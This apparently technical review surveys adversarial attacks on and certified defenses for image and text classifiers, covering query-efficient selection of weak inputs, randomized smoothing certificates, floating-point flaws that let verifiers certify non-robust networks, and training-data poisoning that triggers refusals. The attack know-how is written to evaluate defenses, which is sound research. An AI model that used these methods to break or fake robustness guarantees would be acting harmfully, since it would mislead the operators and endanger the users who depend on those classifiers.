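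Confidence was much worse at identifying the strongest images. For CIFAR-100 images that resisted large changes on all four networks, the detector scored 0.565, compared with 0.074 for the average confidence of the other three networks and 0.026 for the target network's own confidence. This hardly matters to an attacker looking for weak images, but a developer shouldn't treat high confidence as a sign of robustness.

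With text classifiers, by contrast, a sentence that was weak against one attack was hardly more likely than any other to be weak against a second. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) reports a rank correlation between 0.03 and 0.17 for two attacks that replace words. A detector trained with one attack beat confidence at predicting which movie reviews that attack would break, with an F1 of 0.461 compared with about 0.24, but it did no better than confidence at predicting which reviews the other attack would break. Raina and Gales attribute the difference to the attacks' rules for an acceptable change. For example, one attack may allow only close synonyms while another allows any word that a language model rates as plausible, so they search different sets of sentences.

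This unpredictability does not protect the classifier. Four attacks each broke 61% to 85% of the movie reviews that the models had classified correctly, and together they broke 96% to 98%. An attacker with several methods has little need to choose a weak review, because at least one of them will break almost any review.

### What it costs to find weak inputs

An attacker who can predict which inputs are weak must still query the target to confirm them, and each query may cost money or expose the attacker. Suya, Chi and colleagues, in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, measured how many queries this takes against a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand attacks. Their attacker had 1,000 images, could see the network's score for every class, and needed to cause errors on any ten of the images.

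An attacker who took the images in random order and tried each one until it broke or reached a limit needed 24,054 queries on average. One who started with the most promising images needed 20.4, and one with perfect foresight would have needed 10.

Most of this reduction in queries came from trying each image only once, not from ranking the images. In both cases, the attacker had used their own networks, which were similar to the target, to prepare an altered version of every image in advance. About a tenth of these fooled the target at once, so submitting each one once, in random order, produced ten errors after 100.8 queries. The attacker who needed 24,054 queries had the same prepared images but, whenever one failed, kept searching from it before trying the next. Moving on after one query therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of about 240. Starting with the images that had been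 easiest to alter on the attacker's own networks cut it by a further factor of five, to 20.4.

Ranking made more difference after the prepared images had run out and the attacker had to search for a new change to each remaining image. Breaking ten more images took 26,336 queries when the attacker tried them in random order, 3,465 when it ranked them using its own networks, and 1,248 when it ranked them by the target's loss, which here measures how far the right class's score is ahead of the runner-up's.

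The attack can work without networks of its own. Ranking the original images by the target's loss reduced the number of queries needed for ten errors from 25,005 to 1,070. Scoring 1,000 images takes 1,000 queries, so the ranking probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,070.

The same ranking helped much less on ImageNet, where the attacker had 100 images and needed a particular wrong answer from an undefended network. The first success took 32,490 queries with the ranking and 22,178 in random order. For ten successes, the ranking saved 39% of the queries, compared with 96% on CIFAR-10. Suya and colleagues speculate that ImageNet networks fit natural photographs so closely that their scores on unchanged images poorly predict how easily those images break. Ranking worked better when the attacker began with images altered to fool other networks. Trying each of these once, and then ranking the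 rest by the target's loss, reduced the queries needed for ten successes from 285,855 to 78,844.

These numbers come from the networks and attacks of 2019, but they show that a query limit can be weaker than it looks. A limit of 50 queries per user would seem strict to a developer who assumed that attackers pick images at random and work on each until it breaks, since ten successes would then take thousands of queries. On the CIFAR-10 network, it would not stop an attacker who prepared and ranked the images first and tried each only once. In terms of the earlier bound, this attacker has a candidate pool of 1,000 but does most of the examining without querying the network.

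Published certificates can help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues used them in an attack that finds smaller changes than other attacks do. They recommend that a system release only the predicted class, but left testing how well this protects the system to future work. Withholding only the certificate would not be enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it. Releasing only the class would also deny an attacker the scores needed to rank images by the target's loss, but it would not stop an attacker who prepares images on other networks or owns a copy of the classifier.

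### Ease of attack and certified radius

Raina and Gales, like Suya and colleagues, rank images by how easily they break on networks without certificates. Ranking by certified radius might identify different images as the weakest. If so, an attacker who knows only the certificates would waste effort on images that are hard to break, and a developer who strengthens the images with the smallest radii might miss the ones attackers prefer.

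The two rankings would be identical if the smallest successful change were always the same multiple of the certified radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two distances for each input, using a network that predicts numerical values instead of a class on a rotation task with MNIST digits. The smallest change the attack found was 3.4 times the certified radius on average, and between two and five times for most inputs. These figures leave out 18 inputs that the attack could not break within its search limit.

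With multiples between two and five, ranking inputs by certified radius can put those with similar radii in the wrong order. An input with a radius of 0.2 and a multiple of five breaks at 1.0, while one with a radius of 0.3 and a multiple of two breaks at 0.6. But an input whose radius is less than two fifths of another's must break sooner. The ranking would therefore separate very weak inputs from strong ones, but it wouldn't reliably order the weak ones. This is encouraging for using certificates to find weak inputs, although these multiples come from a regression task, and those for smoothed classifiers may vary more. In Cohen and colleagues' attack on ImageNet, some images broke within 1.5 times their radius and almost half survived at twice their radius, though a better attack would have broken some of those.

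For smoothed classifiers, there is an indirect reason to expect weakly certified inputs to be somewhat easier to attack. A smoothing radius is calculated from the winning class's share of the votes, which is a kind of confidence, and Raina and Gales found ordinary confidence about as good as a trained detector at identifying attackable images. However, ordinary confidence comes from a single run on a clean image, so the vote share could be a better or worse guide. Nanda and colleagues' comparison of groups is less encouraging, since smoothing and attacks often identified different groups as weak, though partly because the attacks targeted the unsmoothed network.

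To check whether a classifier's weakly certified images are easier to break, a developer can attack the smoothed classifier and calculate the rank correlation between each image's certified radius and the smallest change that alters its predicted class. This is quick for small images. At σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues' attack took about half a second per CIFAR-10 image, including certification, so the 10,000-image test set would take about an hour and a half.

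## How much a finite test set can say about the weakest inputs

Published figures come from a limited number of test images, and an attacker may be able to examine many more. A few hundred images are enough to estimate an average fairly well. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The weakest inputs are much harder to measure. If an attacker picks the weakest of 1,000 candidates, that input has an even chance of being among the weakest 0.07% of all inputs, and about seven in ten random test sets of 500 images contain no image that weak.

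### When every test image is certified

If a share q of all natural inputs is uncertified, a random test set of n images misses all of them with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A developer who finds all n images certified can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3/n of all inputs are uncertified. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials, where a side effect seen in none of n patients may still affect up to about 3/n of patients in general.

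For 500 images the limit is 0.6%. A pool of 1,000 candidates could then contain six uncertified inputs on average, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 99.8%. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were certified, the limit would be 0.03%, and the chance for a pool of the same size could still be as high as 26%. The rule also applies to subgroups such as ImageNet classes, which have 50 validation images each. Even if a classifier certified all 50 images in a class, up to 6% of that class could be uncertified.

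The same arithmetic applies to the smallest radius in a test set. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of all inputs have a smaller radius. The exact limit, which matters for very small test sets, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The smallest of model A's ten radii was 0.40, so up to 26% of the inputs outside that test set could have a smaller radius. Testing more images lowers this percentage, but no number of images can establish a minimum radius for the whole population. If one input in a billion has a radius of zero, practically no test set will include it.

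The table shows how many test images are needed for their smallest radius to be a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the radius of the weakest candidate in an attacker's pool.

| Candidates | Images needed to bound the weakest candidate's median radius | Images needed to bound the radius it reaches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 585 |
| 100 | 433 | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | about 58,400 |

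The last figure is larger than ImageNet's whole validation set.

Current CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers misclassify some images, so the table matters mainly when the attacker has to start from a correctly classified one. It would also matter for much more accurate classifiers. The samples of Bosman, Berger and colleagues contain at most 100 correctly classified digits per network, which is enough to bound the median radius of the weakest of 23 candidates. Extending a fitted log-normal curve would give estimates for larger pools, but those estimates would depend on whether the curve keeps its shape below the smallest measured radius, where there are no data to check it.

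### Picking the lowest class or the best network

The lowest certified accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 class was 14%, or seven certified images out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. Their training method raised the count to ten, or 20%, with an interval of 10% to 34%. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. But even if the new method kept all seven certificates and added three, the improvement could be luck, because if the two methods were equally good, three changes would all be gains one time in eight.

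Choosing the lowest of ten estimates also biases the result downward. If all ten classes had a true certified accuracy of 41.4%, the overall figure in that test, the ten measurements would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the lowest would average about 31%. The measured 14% is far below that, so the classes do differ, but the worst class's true accuracy may be slightly higher than 14%.

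Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study this problem for differences in a model's performance between social groups. They find that common summaries, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, a standard way to get a confidence interval by resampling the test data, makes the exaggeration worse because it adds sampling noise a second time. They correct for this by calculating the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling noise, twice if they have bootstrapped. In a dataset on personal income, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after this correction. The corrected variance measures how spread out the groups are, but does not estimate the performance of the lowest-performing group.

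A developer who needs that estimate can use the first sample only to choose the class, then test fresh images from that class to get an unbiased estimate of its certified accuracy. In the example with ten equal classes, this second estimate would average 41.4%. It can be higher than the true worst-class figure because the developer may have chosen the wrong class, but an attacker who chooses from a sample of the same size runs the same risk. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so 950 remain for the class that scored 14%. Certifying them would reduce the margin of error to about 2 percentage points and take about four hours at the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019.

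Without a second sample, a developer can calculate a lower limit on each class's certified accuracy at 99.5% confidence. All ten limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence. If the lowest class has seven certified images out of 50, the developer can conclude only that every class has a certified accuracy of at least about 4%.

Small classes also limit the theory. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on worst-class error that depends on the number of training images in the smallest class, and it applies only if that number is more than eight times the number of classes. The bound does not cover Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and would need more than 1,600 training images in each, but has only 500.

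Choosing the best of several networks creates the opposite bias. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But when an exact verifier tested 100 images per network at an l∞ budget of 0.007, the share certified averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. None of the 11 papers they surveyed gave a confidence interval for its improvement in certified robustness, and the largest gain in each was between 2 and 10 points.

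This is a good reason to report several training runs, but the comparison with published gains is probably too harsh. Le and Cao's networks were not trained for robustness, and their certified accuracy drops steeply around the budget used, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. For example, the easy-image method described earlier had almost the same ACR averaged over three runs as in its main result.

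To test whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on them. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so some networks really were more robust than others. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.31. They suggest that robustness may not carry over to new data, but sampling noise could explain much of the low correlation. Chance can move a share measured on 50 images by about 7 points, and the Mars networks differed by only 5 to 6 points for most budgets. Le and Cao also object to choosing the network with the best score. The choice seems legitimate to me only in the sense that a certificate belongs to one network, so its developer has to measure certified accuracy again on fresh images.

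### Errors in the certificates themselves

Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so the expected number of wrong radii among 10,000 images is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues prove this guarantee for an input fixed in advance, and it does not hold for an input picked after seeing the results. A developer could rerun the procedure on one image until it returned the desired radius. If each run has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of giving at least one.

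The simplest correction is to divide the failure probability by the number of images. If each image has a failure probability of 0.001/10,000, or 10⁻⁷, the chance that any of the 10,000 radii is wrong is at most 0.001. The guarantee then covers whichever of these images anyone picks afterwards.

This correction reduces the certified radius only slightly when N, the number of noisy copies, is large. Chen and colleagues give the exact lower bound on p_A as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1, where k is the number of votes for the winner. For N = 100,000, the correction lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the radius for an image with 90,000 votes for the winner from 1.26σ to 1.25σ. With 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius falls further, from 2.46σ to 2.14σ.

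Even without the correction, most false radii are only slightly too large. If the true p_A is 0.9 and N is 100,000, a false radius exceeds the correct one by about 0.0015σ on average. Since images usually withstand changes well beyond their smoothing radius, an attacker would rarely gain anything from such an error.

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues bound the effect of false certificates on certified accuracy. If the procedure certifies Y of m test images at ε, then with confidence 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on that test set is at least:

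(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

An image that is not robust at ε enters the count with probability at most α, so the count includes at most αm false entries on average. The two terms after α allow for the chance that a run has more false entries than that.

With α and ρ both at 0.001, the adjustment lowers a certified accuracy of 50% on 10,000 images only to 49.8%. It matters more in the lower tail. If the procedure certified all 10,000 images, the formula would allow about 14 false certificates, or 0.14% of the test set, which is almost five times the 0.03% that the rule of three allows for inputs outside the test set. A claim about such rare inputs therefore needs a much smaller α than the usual 0.001.

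### Rounding errors

Both the smoothing proof and most deterministic proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier that exploits this rounding. It takes a single number and checks whether subtracting 210/255 and adding it back returns exactly the same number. This happens for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but only 46% of noisy copies of 0, because rounding leaves a trace of the original number in each copy. The proof does not account for this trace. At σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away.

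There is a proof that a classifier can certify 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 3 even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could build this trick into a normal network to fake certificates on a known test set. For the ordinary classifiers tested, a corrected procedure gave very similar certificates with almost no extra computation, so the danger comes mainly from a supplier who wants to cheat.

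Rounding can also invalidate certificates for unaltered test images on networks that were not built to exploit it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* had shown violations around images with adjusted brightness, and Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found them around natural inputs. They moved an MNIST image towards the decision boundary in tiny steps until the network's answer changed, then asked a verifier to certify that distance. One verifier wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and another, on a different small network, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671.

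These rounding errors help an attacker little, because the change needed to alter the image's classification is almost exactly as large as the true robust radius. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't work in general. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by more than 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values that rounding could produce and reduced their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero.

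Using interval arithmetic in the verifier does not guarantee how the network will behave on other hardware. Computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. In one standard format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that pass verification but misbehave in a chosen environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. An attacker who can only choose natural inputs cannot carry out this attack, because it requires control over the network's design. Differences between machines also occur without an attacker. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports adversarial examples that worked on one machine and failed on another.

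General-purpose tools that verify a network's program code, including rounding, are not yet a reliable alternative. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they reached no conclusion on most of 912 test problems, and 3% of all their verdicts were wrong. Many of these errors were false alarms, but one tool also labeled unsafe networks as safe.

### When the attacker's inputs differ from the test set

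Certified accuracy, and every confidence limit calculated from it, holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test set, even though a correct certificate holds for its image wherever the image came from. If one photograph in a thousand shows fog and the classifier fails on all of those, an attacker can exploit this by waiting for a foggy day. A random test set of 500 photographs has a 61% chance of containing no foggy ones.

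Fog is one of the conditions under which smoothing does badly. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, certified CIFAR-10 images after applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They tested Gaussian training and two methods that produce larger radii on clean images. Fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter broad areas of an image, lowered the average certified radius (ACR) by up to 54%. Fine-grained corruptions such as random noise did much less damage. Networks trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on the same images under attack, so the images were still recognisable.

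Training on images with a wider range of distortions recovered part of the loss. These results are from 2021, before smoothing used diffusion models, and newer classifiers may do better. They are also averages, so we can't tell from them how many more images had a radius of zero.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar loss for a related kind of guarantee, split conformal prediction. This method returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, and a developer calibrates it on clean images. The share of ImageNet images whose set contained the right label fell from 87% under mild random noise to 50% under severe noise. Methods that allowed for a shift in advance did better, but they also got worse as the noise increased.

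Some guarantees cover a change in the inputs directly. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the loss of accuracy when the new inputs lie within a stated Wasserstein distance of the old ones. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a similar bound from a certified limit on how fast the classifier's loss can change. It assumes that each input's correct label stays the same, because unlabelled data from the new setting cannot show whether the labels have changed. The user must also assume a limit on the distance or estimate one from data.

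That limit is realistic for a new camera or a gradual change in the weather. But an attacker who submits the same weak image every time replaces the distribution with a single point. Most other images are many units away from that point, while ε is only 0.5 or 1.0, so a bound that allowed for such a shift could not rule out an accuracy of zero.

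## Checking each input in use and certifying whole sets of inputs

A certificate for a test image does not protect another image that an attacker picks later. A system in use can avoid this problem by certifying each input it receives. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) call this online certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. Offline certification instead measures certified accuracy on a test set before release. In online certification, the system returns its answer if the input has a certified radius of at least ε. Otherwise it refuses and passes the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer.

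### Refusing uncertified inputs

Suppose an attacker changes a natural input x into x′, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the system accepts x′. The classifier must then give both the same answer:

1. The system accepted x′, so every input within ε of x′ gets the same answer as x′.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of those inputs and f(x) = f(x′).
3. If the classifier is right about x, and the change is too small to alter the true class, it is also right about x′.

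The proof uses only the certificate of x′, so x doesn't need one. For example, if a correctly classified photograph lies 0.1 from the decision boundary and the attacker's budget is 0.5, the attacker can easily push it across. But every misclassified point the attacker can reach is within 0.5 of the original, which has a different answer, so none of these points can have a certified radius above 0.5, and the system refuses them.

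An attacker who finds a weakly certified input can therefore use it to cause a refusal but not an accepted error. Against the best CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, an attacker with a budget of 0.42 and ten candidate images had a chance of success between 53% and 99.7%. With the check, the chance is at most 53%, because only misclassified images help the attacker.

With smoothing, an attacker can submit the same altered image repeatedly until it passes with a false certificate. A much smaller α makes this unlikely and reduces the radius only slightly. With α = 10⁻⁷, the chance of a false certificate in 1,000 submissions is at most 0.01%.

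### Errors that pass the check

The system also accepts a misclassified natural image if its radius is large enough. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports how many test images its certifier accepted and how many of those the network classified correctly. The rest were certified but misclassified.

| Test set | ε (l2) | Wrong before any check | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Right but refused | Errors among accepted images |
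|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.6% | 95.40% | 0.34% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 10.9% | 79.54% | 4.11% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 35.95% | 10.17% | 21.8% | 22.1% |

The check filters out more than half of the natural errors on each test set, because misclassified images tend to have small radii. Even so, more than a fifth of the accepted answers on CIFAR-10 are wrong. The CIFAR-10 network is weak by current standards, and a more accurate one should do better.

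An attacker can exploit more images than those in the "accepted but wrong" column by moving a misclassified image deeper into the wrong region. Suppose such an image has a radius of 0.3 and the system requires 0.5. The system refuses the original image, but if the attacker moves it 0.2 directly away from the boundary, its radius may rise to 0.5, and the system then accepts the wrong answer. The share of natural inputs that an attacker can exploit therefore lies between the share that is certified but wrong and the total error rate.

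For the Fashion-MNIST network, this range is 4.1% to 10.9%, and a developer could narrow it by trying to push each misclassified test image into a certified region. An attacker needs between 7 and 17 random candidates for a better than even chance of finding a usable one, or between 43 and 204 on MNIST. So the check stops perturbations from creating new errors, but the test set attack still works.

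The proof also requires the attacker to stay within ε. Larger changes that are still hard to notice can produce a wrong answer with a large, valid certificate, as shown in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) and *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues).

### What refusal costs

The system refuses many legitimate inputs. At a budget of 0.42, LipNeXt would refuse 36.9% of CIFAR-10 images even though it classifies them correctly. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the refused inputs. A mail provider can hold a doubtful message for review, but a car that has to recognise an obstacle has no time to wait for one. A malware detector may have to treat every refusal as a detection, and would then block harmless programs.

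*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports how long different methods took to certify the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Randomized smoothing took 36,845.5 seconds, or 3.7 seconds per image. The paper's own Lipschitz network took 0.4 seconds for the whole set, but it certified fewer images at a radius of 0.14 (58.4%, compared with 64.2%).

A run-time check can take much less computation than these smoothing figures suggest, because it only has to decide whether the prediction is certified at one radius. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the winning class needs about 84% of the votes. 45 fresh noisy copies that all agree are enough to establish this, even with half of α set aside for a second attempt. The system needs the full 100,000 copies only if the first 45 do not all agree.

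Attackers can also provoke refusals. With smoothing and Lipschitz certificates, a change of size ε lowers the radius by at most ε, so an input that starts with a radius of 2ε stays accepted, apart from sampling error. Under denoised smoothing, 12.0% of ImageNet images have a radius between 0.5 and 1.0, and an attacker who can make changes of up to size 0.5 may be able to turn correct, accepted answers on these images into refusals. An attacker who only wants to overload the fallback can send unperturbed natural images that the system already refuses.

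Lorenz and colleagues were the first to study attacks meant to cause refusals, though their attacks tamper with the training data. Adding 1% poisoned examples cut the share of inputs certified by up to 95 percentage points among inputs that carried a hidden trigger. They point out that a fallback with limited resources has to sacrifice either the quality of its answers or its availability.

### Certifying every possible starting point

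A developer who knows every possible starting point in advance can certify each one once, before release, and doesn't need to refuse any inputs at run time. The smallest radius then holds for the whole set, and the rule of three is unnecessary because there are no unseen inputs. If the classifier is right about every member and every radius is at least ε, an attacker who stays within ε gains nothing by choosing the weakest input.

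Filters for known illegal images come close to this situation. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash turn each uploaded image into a short code, called a perceptual hash, and compare it with the codes of known illegal images. Small changes to an image should leave the code nearly the same, but adversarial perturbations can change it much more. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to train hashing networks that have provable guarantees.

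Someone who wants to get a known illegal image past such a filter has to start from an image in the database, so the organisation that holds the images can certify each one. Yang and colleagues also consider the opposite attack, a collision, in which a harmless image gets the code of an illegal one. That attack can start from any image, so certifying the database doesn't rule it out.

With smoothing, the allowed failure probability has to be divided among all the images in the set. If the total is 0.001 for a million images, each certificate may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹, which lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. Computing time is the greater obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, and at that rate a million images would take one graphics card three and a half years. Certifying an image with a Lipschitz network, by contrast,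 takes only one run of the network.

Exact verifiers are slow too, and most of them treat each input separately even when many inputs are similar. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying inputs in groups to use that similarity.

Each new member of the set needs its own certificate, and retraining the network invalidates all the old ones. But the developer learns exactly which members fail and can add a separate safeguard for those.

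The set must consist of the inputs themselves. A list of ten banned people does not give a finite set of inputs, because the camera takes a new picture at every visit, and two pictures of the same face usually differ by far more than ε.

### Global robustness

A local certificate covers one input, while a global guarantee would cover all possible inputs, including untested ones. No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious version, which requires the same answer for any two inputs within ε of each other, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

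Leino and colleagues solve this by adding an output, ⊥, that means "refuse". They call a classifier globally robust at ε if, for every two inputs within ε of each other, both get the same class or at least one gets ⊥. The refusals then form a band between the regions of different classes. A classifier that refuses everything also meets this definition, so the guarantee is useful only if certified accuracy is also high.

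Their network computes the refusal along with its ordinary scores. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, Kᵢ a bound on how fast that score can change as the input moves, and j the class with the highest score. The score for ⊥ is the largest value, over all other classes i, of:

yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

If the score for ⊥ exceeds yⱼ, the network refuses. Suppose the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.0 and every K is 1. At ε = 0.3, the score for ⊥ is 2.6 and the network answers. At ε = 0.6, it is 3.2 and the network refuses. The bounds K are the same for every input, so a developer computes them once, after training. During training, ⊥ always counts as a wrong answer, which trains the network to give the right class a larger lead.

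This builds the run-time check into the network. Leino and colleagues prove that refusing inputs with a radius below ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. If two accepted inputs within ε of each other had different answers, the point halfway between them would lie within both certified radii and would need both answers. But the guarantee covers only pairs in which the network accepts both inputs. With a budget of 0.5, a check at 0.25 refuses the earlier photograph that lies 0.1 from the boundary, but an attacker can move it 0.5 straight across the boundary, to a point 0.4 beyond it, where the check may accept the wrong answer. An attacker who chooses the starting point will look for such photographs, so the system has to refuse inputs with a radius below ε.

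#### Flaws in the first certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier for these networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code written in it. In the process, they found three flaws in the original code.

The most serious problem concerned the bounds K. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, which made the bounds too small for layers with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which hardly affects the network's true Lipschitz constants. The old code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Out of 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 that the code had certified.

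An attacker needs control over the network's weights to exploit this flaw. Anyone with a copy of the network could exploit a second flaw. The code certified, at any radius, every input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues could find one with a simple search, though it need not resemble any natural image. The third flaw was a rounding error that could turn a bound into zero.

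Even without these mistakes, the original method wasn't strictly sound, because it approaches the bounds from below and may stop too early. The new certifier approaches them from above. For normally trained networks, this lowered the certified share by only 0.02 percentage points on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, after which each input took about 8 milliseconds. The proof still assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers.

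#### Confidence levels that guarantee robustness

Lipschitz networks need special training. For other networks, a verifier can search for a confidence level above which every possible input is robust. The system then accepts an input only if the network's confidence on it is above that level, which takes a single run of the network to check.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines confidence as the highest score's lead over the second highest. Its verifier, VHAGaR, computes upper and lower bounds on the smallest lead that guarantees robustness. After at most three hours per problem, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an older verifier.

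They also tried to estimate the level by searching a dataset for confidently classified inputs whose predicted class a perturbation could still change. VHAGaR's lower limit was 9.2 times as high, so a developer who relied on the dataset would have set the level much too low. Part of the difference comes from meaningless images. VHAGaR covers every possible combination of pixel values because nobody has a formal definition of a natural image, so the level it finds may be higher than natural images require.

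Other verifiers measure confidence as the probability the network assigns to its answer. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require that if an input's confidence exceeds a level τ, every input within ε of it gets the same class. They use binary search to find the lowest τ for which this holds, but they tested only networks with up to 15 hidden units.

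In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) verify much larger networks by directly bounding the difference between the outputs for two nearby inputs. They consider the 2024 requirement, which they call asymmetric, too strict. They propose a symmetric one that applies only if the network's confidence is above τ for both inputs, because, they argue, a sensible system ignores low-confidence answers.

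That reasoning fails if the attacker can choose the starting point. Suppose τ is 80%, and the network correctly recognises a dog in a photograph with 60% confidence. A change within ε might make the network classify the photograph as a cat with 95% confidence. The symmetric property allows this because the original was below 80%, so the system would accept the wrong answer. The asymmetric property rules it out because an altered photograph classified with 95% confidence must have the same class as all its neighbours, including the original.

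The table shows the lowest confidence levels for which Athavale, Teuber and colleagues proved each property within two hours. Here ε limits the change to each input value separately.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
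| Same network | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The budgets are small. For the activity network, 0.01 is half a percent of each value's range, and at that budget the stronger property needs a confidence of 99%. A system that accepted only such answers might refuse a large share of ordinary inputs. The networks are also far smaller than an image classifier such as LipNeXt, which has hundreds of millions of parameters. For large image classifiers, a built-in refusal like that of Leino and colleagues is more practical.

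### Noise adapted to each input

None of these methods strengthens weak inputs. Input-dependent smoothing tries to do so by choosing σ separately for each input. An image near a decision boundary gets less noise so that the classifier can still recognise it, and an image far from any boundary gets more, which raises its maximum certified radius.

The usual smoothing proof assumes that an input and its neighbours all get the same σ. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) worked out what happens if they don't. Because a CIFAR-10 image has so many pixel values, nearly all of its noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the original. With σ = 0.5, that distance is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. With σ = 0.45, it is about 24.9. A base classifier could therefore distinguish the two values of σ by the amount of noise alone and assign a different class to each. Two almost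 identical images with these different values of σ would then get different classes, and a valid certificate must allow for this worst case.

Súkeník and colleagues calculate how close the two values of σ must be for any certificate to be possible. If p_A is 0.999, the neighbour's σ must be at least 90.8% of the input's own σ on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. With a fixed σ of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image with this p_A has a certified radius of 1.55. If σ varies, the same image cannot be certified even to a radius of 1.0 when any image within that distance uses a σ below about 0.477, and in practice the values must be even closer.

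So σ can change only slowly from one image to the next, and more slowly when the images have more pixels. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the certificates of several earlier methods are not justified, because those methods did not account for this limit. Their own method stays within the limit and eased some of the problems of a fixed σ on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but they write that the design still needs improvement.

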